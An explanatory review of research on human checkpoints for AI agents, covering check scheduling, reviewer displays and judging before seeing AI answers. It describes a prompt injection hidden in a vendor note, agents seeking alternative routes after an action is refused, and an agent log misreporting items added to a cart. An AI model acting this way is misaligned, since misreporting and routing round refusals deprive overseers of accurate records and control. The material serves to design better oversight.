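Some systems combine all three placements. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) write in *When Should Users Check?* that Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, lets users reject plans, pause the work and approve particular steps. They argue that such systems give users ways to intervene but leave open when to use them.

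### A model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of them disliked checking the work only at the end. When the final result looked wrong, most participants reread the record from the beginning, found the faulty step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it repeated the work from there. Zhou and colleagues call this cycle confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

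Their model turns the cycle into a scheduling problem: where should the checks go if a person wants a correct result in the least time? It assumes that each step has a known probability of being right and that one wrong step makes every later state wrong. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let V(*j*) be the least expected time needed to finish from a verified step *j*. The expected time to finish the whole task is then:

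T[i,j] = confirmation time + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + the sum, over each possible first wrong step m, of P(m is the first wrong step) × (diagnosis + correction + redo + V(m−1))

Confirmation happens whatever the outcome. If everything is right, the person continues from *j*. If step *m* was the first mistake, the person inspects steps *i*+1 to *m*, corrects step *m*, and waits while the agent repeats steps *m* to *j*. The work then resumes from step *m*−1, the last step known to be right, because the repeated steps could also fail. The equation leaves out the agent's first attempt because it takes the same time under every schedule.

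Trying every possible schedule would be slow for a long task, so Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and reuses the answers. The calculation begins at the last step, where a check is required, and moves back one step at a time. For each starting point, it compares every possible position for the next check and stores the best. When it reaches the first step, it has the best schedule for the whole task. The method leaves out correction time, because someone must correct each mistake wherever the checks are.

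A two-step task shows the trade-off. Let each confirmation, each inspection of a step and each repeated step take one unit of time, and let the agent get each step right 90% of the time. Once step one is verified, the person needs one check. There is also a 10% chance of inspecting and repeating step two and then facing the same situation again:

V = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V), so V = 1.33

Checking after each step means going through this twice, which costs 2.67 units. If the person checks only at the end, there are two ways to find a mistake. With probability 10%, step one was wrong, and the person inspects one step, waits for two and starts again. With probability 9%, step one was right and step two was wrong, and the person inspects two steps, waits for one and still has V to go:

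E = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + E) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), so E = 1.88

The same calculation at other levels of accuracy gives the following times.

| Accuracy per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 62% | about 5.7 | about 5.7 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |

When the agent's accuracy is below about 62%, an early check saves more repeated work than it adds. Above that, the extra check usually finds no mistakes. In longer tasks, intermediate checks are worthwhile even at higher accuracies, because an early mistake spoils more steps. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and only a final check when it was 99%. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those steps.

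### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took without them. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

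Almost all of the time saved came from early mistakes. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the beginning and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. This supports careful review near the start of a task. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, which a person could correct at plan approval, before work begins.

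The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. The paired trials behind the comparison all contained an error, although each participant also had one trial without an error. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues gave the model, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks can only lengthen those runs. The experiment also compared the model's schedule with a single final check, not with simple alternatives such as a check halfway through. The results are therefore good evidence for checking before the end, but weaker evidence that people need this particular model to decide where.

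The comparison with current products is also dated. Zhou and colleagues described confirmation at the end as the dominant approach, based partly on tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. OpenAI now marks that product's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated, and both ChatGPT Wallet and Claude Code ask users for decisions before the work is complete.

### What a time-saving schedule leaves out

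The model minimises time, so it counts a mistake only as the time needed to find it and redo the work. That is reasonable for an image edit. But in the two-step task, step one might record a supplier's bank account and step two might send the money. At 90% accuracy, the fastest schedule has only one check, after the money has gone, when redoing the work can't recover it.

Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest adding money and risk to the cost of an error, and exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy. The method needs only a small change to include these checkpoints. A designer can place one before each irreversible action and forbid any interval between checks from crossing it. Dynamic programming can still choose the optional checks in between. A mandatory checkpoint must show the action the agent is about to take, whereas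 the model's ordinary checks cover what the agent has already done.

The model also assumes that a person who checks a wrong result always notices the error. In the small preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they could see that something had gone wrong but could not find where. If a person missed an error at an intermediate check, they would later search for it only in the steps after that check, because the model treats every step before a successful check as correct.

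The value of a checkpoint depends on the reviewer's catch rate. Let *q* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm if it goes ahead, and *c* the catch rate. The checkpoint prevents expected harm of *q* × *c* × *H* and leaves *q* × (1 − *c*) × *H*. Ignoring false alarms, it is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose one in a hundred changed accounts is fraudulent, the payment is $20,000, none of it can be recovered, and each review costs $10. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss per changed account is $200. The two lower catch rates in the table come from Yan's experiment and Anthropic's, and are only illustrations because neither experiment involved invoices.

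| Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | $0 |
| 60% | $120 | $80 |
| 13.6% | $27 | $173 |

Even the weakest reviewer here saves more than the $10 the review costs, but a company that looked only at this saving could overlook the $173 still at risk. If fraud were ten times rarer, this reviewer would prevent less than $3 of loss, and the checkpoint would no longer pay for itself. The company could then drop the checkpoint and accept an expected loss of $20 each time. It could also improve the review, for example by requiring a call to the supplier, or limit the harm by delaying large payments to new accounts.

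Under the timing model, better agents get fewer checks, which is correct if the only aim is to save time. However, the contrast between Anthropic's testers and the people in smaller experiments suggests that rare errors are probably harder to notice. As accuracy rises, *q* falls and *c* may fall with it, which would make the remaining errors more likely to get through. Zhou and colleagues accept that the purpose of checking changes when errors become rare, and suggest that occasional checks would then serve mainly to keep people's trust in the agent realistic.

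Relying on the agent's record has a further problem. Zhou and colleagues propose starting with an accuracy figure from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. If the starting estimate counts as nine successes in ten attempts, ninety more successes raise it from 90% to 99%. Processing ninety honest invoices could therefore lead to the removal of most checks, although those invoices are no evidence of whether a fraudster will write next week. An error that the reviewer missed would also count as a success and raise the estimate.

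### When the agent runs for hours

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer sits and waits. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants spent about 78% of the measured time watching the agent work. People increasingly leave agents alone for much longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented auto mode as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks for long-running work, and *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run of OpenAI's Codex. If the reviewer has gone home, an extra hour of repeated work takes little of their attention, but a question the agent asks at midnight may wait until morning. The timing model has no separate term for that delay.

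When an agent reaches a checkpoint, the software should hold only the action under review and whatever depends on it, while unrelated work continues. In the payment run, the thirty-nine ordinary payments can go ahead after their grouped review while the fortieth waits. If the packaging supplier sends another invoice the following week, that payment must wait too, since it would go to the same unverified account. Meanwhile, the agent can collect old invoices and find the telephone number on file before the change. It should not write to the supplier to ask about the new account, because the message might go to a fraudster.

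The hold has to cover every tool call that would have the same effect, because an agent that is refused one may try another. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of OpenAI's internal use, the automated reviewer refused seven actions, and in four cases the agent found a safer alternative. That is usually welcome, but an agent that cannot make a bank transfer might try to pay the same unverified supplier through a different payment service. The payment software should treat both attempts as the same held payment.

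Instructions given at the start of a long run are a poor substitute for a hold. Claude Code's classifier follows a request such as "wait until I review before deploying", but Anthropic warns that the request can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends writing a rule that blocks the action. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a more general version of such a rule, in which developers define checkpoints in the application's specification and software outside the agent enforces them.

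Some requests will go unanswered. An approval system could let an action proceed if nobody objects within a fixed time, but silence does not show that anyone has seen the request, let alone judged it. Reviewers are also most likely to leave a request unanswered at night, during holidays and when they already have too much to do. An attacker who knew the rule could send the changed bank details on a Friday evening and wait for the time limit to pass.

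When Claude Code runs without a user present, it takes the safer course and denies any action that would need approval, unless the developer has set up another way to grant it. The agent carries on with what it can still do. A company payment system can also send the held request to a second named person after a few hours. If neither person has answered by the deadline, it can leave the invoice unpaid and tell both why. The supplier may complain about the late payment, but the company can still pay the invoice.

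Approvals should also expire. Chen and colleagues describe how an agent can click on the wrong thing because the screen changed after it looked. An approval that waits overnight can likewise be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. If the reviewer approves $20,000 to a particular account on Monday, and the amount or the account has changed by Tuesday, the software should ask for approval again.

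Waiting for a person can sometimes cause harm. An agent that looks after a company's servers may find an intruder at three in the morning, when waiting for approval would let the attack continue. The company can authorise a limited emergency step in advance, such as disconnecting the affected machine. The agent may then take that step without waiting for an answer, but it must still get a person's approval before doing anything harder to reverse, such as erasing the machine.

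## What to show the person at a checkpoint

Holding a payment overnight gives the reviewer time to check it, but how well they can check it depends on what the screen shows. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that showing only the proposed action turns review into a formality. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, and highlighting the key factors so that nobody has to read raw logs. This is a vendor's advice, and experiments support some parts of it better than others.

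A designer has at least seven kinds of material to choose from, and each can hide something about the fortieth invoice.

| Display | What the reviewer would see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every step the agent took, with its stated reasons | The change of account, among hundreds of lines |
| Summary | "Invoice matched, record updated, ready to pay" | Where the new account number came from |
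| Plan | Read, match, update records, pay | Anything the agent learned after writing it |
| Exact action | The payee, amount and account number | That the account number is new |
| Before-and-after comparison | The old account number beside the new one | Who asked for the change |
| Assumptions | "The email came from the supplier" | Assumptions that the agent did not list |
| Consequence | "$20,000 will go to an account nobody has verified" | The evidence, unless the screen links to it |

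### The full trace

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of 115 software practitioners said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, and 73.9% said they review its changes. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. Even so, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs. People can reasonably want a record to consult without wanting to read all of it at every checkpoint.

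*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people have a full trace of an agent's actions. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Microsoft's Magentic-UI. The standard Magentic-UI display shows the agent's planned steps, each action, short summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer. Results were better on the other two tasks. Five of ten attempts were wrong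 when the agent collected recipes, and one of nine was wrong when it ordered a pizza.

These figures measure the person and the agent together, and nobody did the tasks without a trace, so they cannot show whether the trace helped, but they show that having the information available was not enough. Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, and one noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

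### Shorter summaries

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries and asked participants to judge finished work:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search covering the correct day, and whether the agent had met each requirement. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as a museum member not wanting to bring guests.

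Participants correctly judged 65% of the wrong results with the specification, 52% with the citation and 39% with the flowchart. The specification also took longest, averaging almost nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for each of the others. These times include thinking aloud. Participants did different tasks with each design, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the errors were to find. Each percentage is based on only 23 judgements.

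The final interface put the specification beside the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the standard one, judging two right and two wrong results with each.

| Measure | Standard display | New interface | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
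| Accuracy on all results | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The effect size here is Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores:

*g* = (average with the new interface − average with the standard display) ÷ standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size

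For confidence, dividing the difference of 1.18 points by a standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction lowers to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The minus sign for time means participants were faster with the new interface.

With only 12 people, the confidence intervals are very wide. The data fit reasonably well with anything from a large time saving to a slight delay, and from an enormous effect on confidence to almost none, so neither result is secure on its own. The accuracy result does not rule out a useful improvement or a moderate decline.

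The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because participants wrongly rejected none of the correct results, compared with two with the standard display. For a checkpoint meant to stop bad payments, the unchanged 54% catch rate matters more than overall accuracy. The study may understate how much the new interface could help, because participants could use a browser freely and many did the task themselves.

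### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". Judging the process this way checks the agent's method but not how well the agent carried it out. Finding the ticket prices, multiplying by four visits and subtracting the cost of the passes is the right way to solve the aquarium problem, even if the agent invented the youth price. A flowchart makes that method easy to see but can leave out the invented price.

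People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the final study, many participants verified the arithmetic or compared the screenshots with the text, then missed an error elsewhere. An invoice that matches its purchase order can reassure a reviewer in the same way, even though the match is not evidence of who owns the bank account.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people were also less likely to examine a model's reasoning when they agreed with its answer. They could accept an argument with a missing step because the step seemed too obvious to state. A reviewer who expects a routine payment may likewise be inclined to agree before reading the agent's explanation.

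In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily check an answer. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
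|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that the trace helped people accept right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones. This is narrower than their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The better evidence of persuasion comes from participants who found a trace helpful, who judged 86.7% of those answers to be right, although only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

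Showing people arguments on both sides led to the fewest mistaken acceptances. It improved on showing no explanation by about seven judgements in a hundred, a small difference for groups of this size. This is still a reason to prefer a balanced explanation to one that only defends the agent's proposal.

Seeing an assistant make mistakes only partly protects people from being misled by it again. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answers afterwards relied less on an assistant that had misled them, but after four consecutive errors it still persuaded them 61% of the time.

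### Taking part in the plan

People might become more critical of an agent if they helped to write its plan or supervised each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. Participants worked on six everyday tasks, including currency exchange, a credit card payment and travel bookings. About half could edit the assistant's plans and, separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan.

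In the experiment, a participant's trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with any lower rating. The average was about 50% in all four groups, so neither kind of involvement improved calibration. Three of the six original plans were sound and three were flawed, so someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%. Most participants came close to doing that. Their trust was calibrated 75% to 97% of the time on tasks with sound plans, but only 3% to 27% on the others.

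This measure is sometimes too harsh. The credit card plan had a middling rating, but the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant always missed one of them when it ran the plan unchanged, yet 89% of the group with no involvement trusted the plan.

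Taking part did help when people could see a particular mistake. The assistant often chose a travel itinerary that did not fit the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate on that task from about 5% to about 22%. But editing could also make plans worse. The average rating of the three sound plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 when participants could change them. Taking part also increased participants' mental workload.

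He et al. suggest that plausible plans mislead people into trusting the assistant. Requiring the person to answer questions about a plan may make them read it more critically. Even so, a later checkpoint should not present the approved plan as evidence that the payment is right.

### When the agent's account differs from the action

In the pizza task, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. Magentic-UI's log showed that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

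Such mismatches are possible because a model writes the descriptions in a trace, just as it writes its answers, and can describe a failed action as successful. Palod and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and many products show only a summary of that reasoning. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents do what they claim.

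A better layout cannot correct an agent's false account of its work. In the final Magentic-UI study, the researchers wrote the list of requirements by hand but relied on the agent's own record to mark which ones were met. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

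The screen should therefore take its facts from the software that carries out the action, which has the tool call with its actual payee, amount and account number. The company's records can supply the previous account number for a before-and-after comparison, and the bank can report whether a transfer went through. None of these experiments tested a before-and-after comparison separately, but Hossain and colleagues found that adding the tool call's exact arguments to a conventional prompt cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3% and lengthened the median decision by about seven seconds.

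### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An exact description of an action can look harmless when the danger lies in earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to fill a file called report.csv with the individual rows of the invoices instead of the totals. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only the totals.

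The changed bank details can cause the same kind of failure. The agent is allowed to update supplier records and to prepare payments for matched invoices. Together, those steps can send $20,000 to an account that nobody has verified.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for this problem. It quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact pending action and states the combined effect of the steps. In the example, it states that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether this breaks the instruction. Each statement links to the recorded events that support it.

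Behind the screen, software records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores its descriptions of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent makes a new file from several others, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ …

This rule may attribute a file to a source that contributed nothing, but it prevents a sensitive source from being left out of the record. If the record is incomplete, the software returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as allowed. The same method could trace an account number in a payment back to the email that supplied it.

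The fairest test of the combined statement compares this screen with a chronological log of the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that volunteers approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen (95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). They also decided about five seconds faster. Most of the improvement over an ordinary prompt came from giving people the facts, so the evidence for assembling those facts into one statement is promising but inconclusive. The statement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

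A statement of the consequence can mislead. In a separate test without reviewers, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment could not show whether they would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries and say reviewers must be able to inspect the evidence.

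One study suggests that people will inspect supporting evidence when it is available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants could click to reveal two passages of evidence for each claim. Most participants (64%) opened both passages every time, and only three never opened any. Explanations did not increase overreliance in this study, and participants often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations. But checking claims was their whole job and the evidence was one click away, so someone approving payments between other duties may open fewer links.

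### The screen for the changed bank details

A poor screen for the fortieth payment might look like this:

> **Payment 40 of 40: ready to pay**
>
> Packaging supplier, $20,000
>
> ✓ Invoice matches purchase order
>
> ✓ Supplier record up to date
>
> ✓ Change of bank confirmed by supplier's email
>
> **Approve** / Reject

The heading gives the reviewer a conclusion before any evidence. The ticks describe a reasonable process, but neither account number appears. The last tick is the worst line because it presents as fact the assumption that most needs checking, that the supplier wrote the email.

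The better version below applies the findings above. Nobody has tested this screen, and most of the findings come from tasks other than paying suppliers.

| Element | What the screen shows | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Pay $20,000 to an account this company has never paid?" | It states the combined effect of the record change and the payment without recommending an answer. |
| Company rule | "Confirm every change of account with the supplier before paying." | The reviewer can judge the payment against the actual rule and does not have to remember it. |
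| Exact payment | Payee, amount, invoice number and full account number, taken from the payment software | The agent's description may differ from the transfer that the bank will receive. |
| Account comparison | The old number with the date of its last payment, beside the new number marked "never paid" | The new number looks ordinary until the reviewer sees the old one. |
| Source of the change | "New number received by email on Tuesday", with links to the email and invoice | The reviewer can inspect the sender's address and see that the change rests on a single message. |
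| Missing evidence | "No record that anyone has confirmed this change with the supplier" | A gap should look like a gap, and a tick would conceal it. |
| Evidence on both sides | "The invoice matches the order. A fraudster with access to the supplier's email could have copied those details." | An argument for only one side can make a wrong proposal more convincing. |
| Contact details | The supplier's telephone number from before the change, with the date the company last edited it | The reviewer needs a source outside the suspicious email, and a recent edit to the number would be another warning. |
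| Cost of a mistake | "The bank may be unable to recover this payment. The invoice is due on Friday." | Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and the due date shows how long the reviewer can safely wait. |
| Choices | "Keep on hold", "Reject" and "Approve", with none selected in advance | Some Magentic-UI users wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting, and a reviewer who has not reached the supplier needs one. |
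| Full trace | A link at the bottom | It is there for an investigation, but the reviewer does not have to read it to find the change of account. |

The other thirty-nine payments do not need this screen, and repeating its warnings on them would only add to approval fatigue.

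## Asking for the person's own judgement first

Even the better payment screen shows the reviewer a proposal before they have said what they think. A designer can reverse that order, so that the reviewer records a judgement before the proposal can influence it. This also makes disagreement visible. A reviewer who has entered "account not confirmed" and then reads "matched, ready to pay" has a contradiction to resolve. If they had read the label first, they might never have formed a view of their own.

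Many working systems show the machine's answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which estimates for officials in Catalonia how likely a prison inmate is to reoffend. The officials see the estimate and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not prove that officials defer too much, because the system may be right about most of the inmates it classes as low risk. But the officials never record what they would have concluded alone, so nobody can tell whether they agree with the estimate or defer to it.

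### Three ways to hold back the AI's answer

Designers have tried three ways of giving people room to think before the AI's answer reaches them:

- **Answering first** means that the person must enter an answer before seeing the AI's, and may then change it.
- **A forced wait** delays the AI's answer for a fixed time. The person can use the time to think, but nothing makes them do so.
- **An answer on request** stays hidden until the person asks for it, which they can do immediately.

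Of the three approaches, only answering first leaves a record of the person's judgement to compare with the AI's answer. The other two take less effort, and a person can complete either without forming a view.

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three against ordinary AI advice. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. They chose each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

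The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each answered two blocks of twelve scored questions, with a different design in each block. A block had no AI, an AI suggestion that appeared immediately, or one of the three forcing designs. The forced wait lasted 30 seconds, while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

The table gives the share of questions in which people found the main source of carbohydrate. The middle column is a rough calculation from the other two.

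| Design | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Wrong advice greatly harmed people's decisions when they saw it immediately, and forcing undid a little under half of that harm. With forcing, the share of people who chose the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice fell from 64% to 48%. For the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

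Forcing did not raise overall accuracy. Based on the calculated column, people appear to have caught more of the AI's mistakes but used slightly fewer of its correct suggestions. That tradeoff is worthwhile at a payment checkpoint, where refusing a legitimate payment causes a delay but accepting a fraudulent one may lose $20,000. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the experiment doesn't support adding the extra step.

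Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 people who had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it means the results describe people who were at least trying, while a company's approval process still includes its least attentive reviewers.

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports forcing designs as a group, but it cannot establish that answering before seeing the AI's answer is the best of them. It found no significant differences among the three designs, and its main results combine all three. Later papers cite it for more specific findings. Agudo and colleagues cite it as showing that people do better if they judge before seeing the AI's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that participants had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs included that step.

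### Effort, and who gains from it

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for suggestions shown immediately. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, but the differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, higher trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction might therefore pick one that lets more errors through. One researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such friction better than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems.

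Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether cognitive forcing helps some people more than others. They used a short questionnaire to measure need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and split the participants in half by score.

| Result when the AI was wrong | Higher half: shown at once | Higher half: forcing | Lower half: shown at once | Lower half: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
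| Found the main source of carbohydrate | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got the complete decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

All three changes were statistically significant in the higher half, but only the first was significant in the lower half. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think hard, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because they report no direct test of whether the two halves gained by different amounts. Both halves became much better at finding the carbohydrate, and the difference in their gains appears mainly in the complete decision, which was harder. The people who gained most were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary advice.

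*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition as a reason to fit the form of AI support to the person. Buçinca and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people with a lower need for cognition might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it, since participants in the lower half did not rate the forcing designs any worse.

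### When a correct first answer does not survive

Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI's answer protects that judgement from the AI's influence, but the person still has to make a final decision after seeing the answer. Agudo and colleagues measured the initial judgement and the final decision separately. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in the third case. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating and half gave it afterwards. Everyone could confirm or modify the AI's rating while it was on the screen.

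The table shows how many people were right about the third case.

| Step | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no AI rating on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first were far more accurate before they saw the wrong rating, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw it. The remaining gap of nine percentage points could be due to chance. Of the 49 people who had judged correctly on their own, at least 17 gave up the right answer.

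The published counts imply that of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended with the right rating, 32 with "medium" and only 10 with the AI's rating. Agudo and colleagues reasonably counted "medium" as wrong, because the statements pointed clearly one way. At a payment checkpoint, however, an unsure reviewer could still stop a fraud by keeping the payment on hold.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases with clearer evidence. Again, people who judged first made better initial judgements in the three cases where the AI was wrong. They rated defendants whom the evidence favoured at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the AI's rating. But when they confirmed or modified the ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

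In these results, people who judged first formed an independent view but did not reliably make a better final decision. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the person should decide first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, but it addresses the weakness they found, because the first reviewer can no longer abandon a correct judgement unnoticed.

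Other research is more favourable to asking first. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's estimate and another afterwards were the most accurate, ahead of people who saw the estimate first and people who never saw one.

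### Trust, confidence and time

Asking clinicians for their own judgement first made little difference to average accuracy in one randomised trial. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems with an AI that also wrote a comparison of its view and theirs. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Deferring to the AI was therefore usually the right choice, and the average can hide what happens in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

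In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed each of 30 patients alone, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, made a final choice and then learned the right answer. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high, compared with 8% if their trust was lower. In these cases of disagreement, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Every doctor answered first, so the study cannot measure how much that step helped, but trust clearly still affected their final choices.

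People's confidence in their first answer also affects whether they adopt the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had answered first. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. Confident people therefore held on to wrong answers as well as right ones. Recording confidence on a form could help a second reviewer interpret a disagreement, but it would not show who was right.

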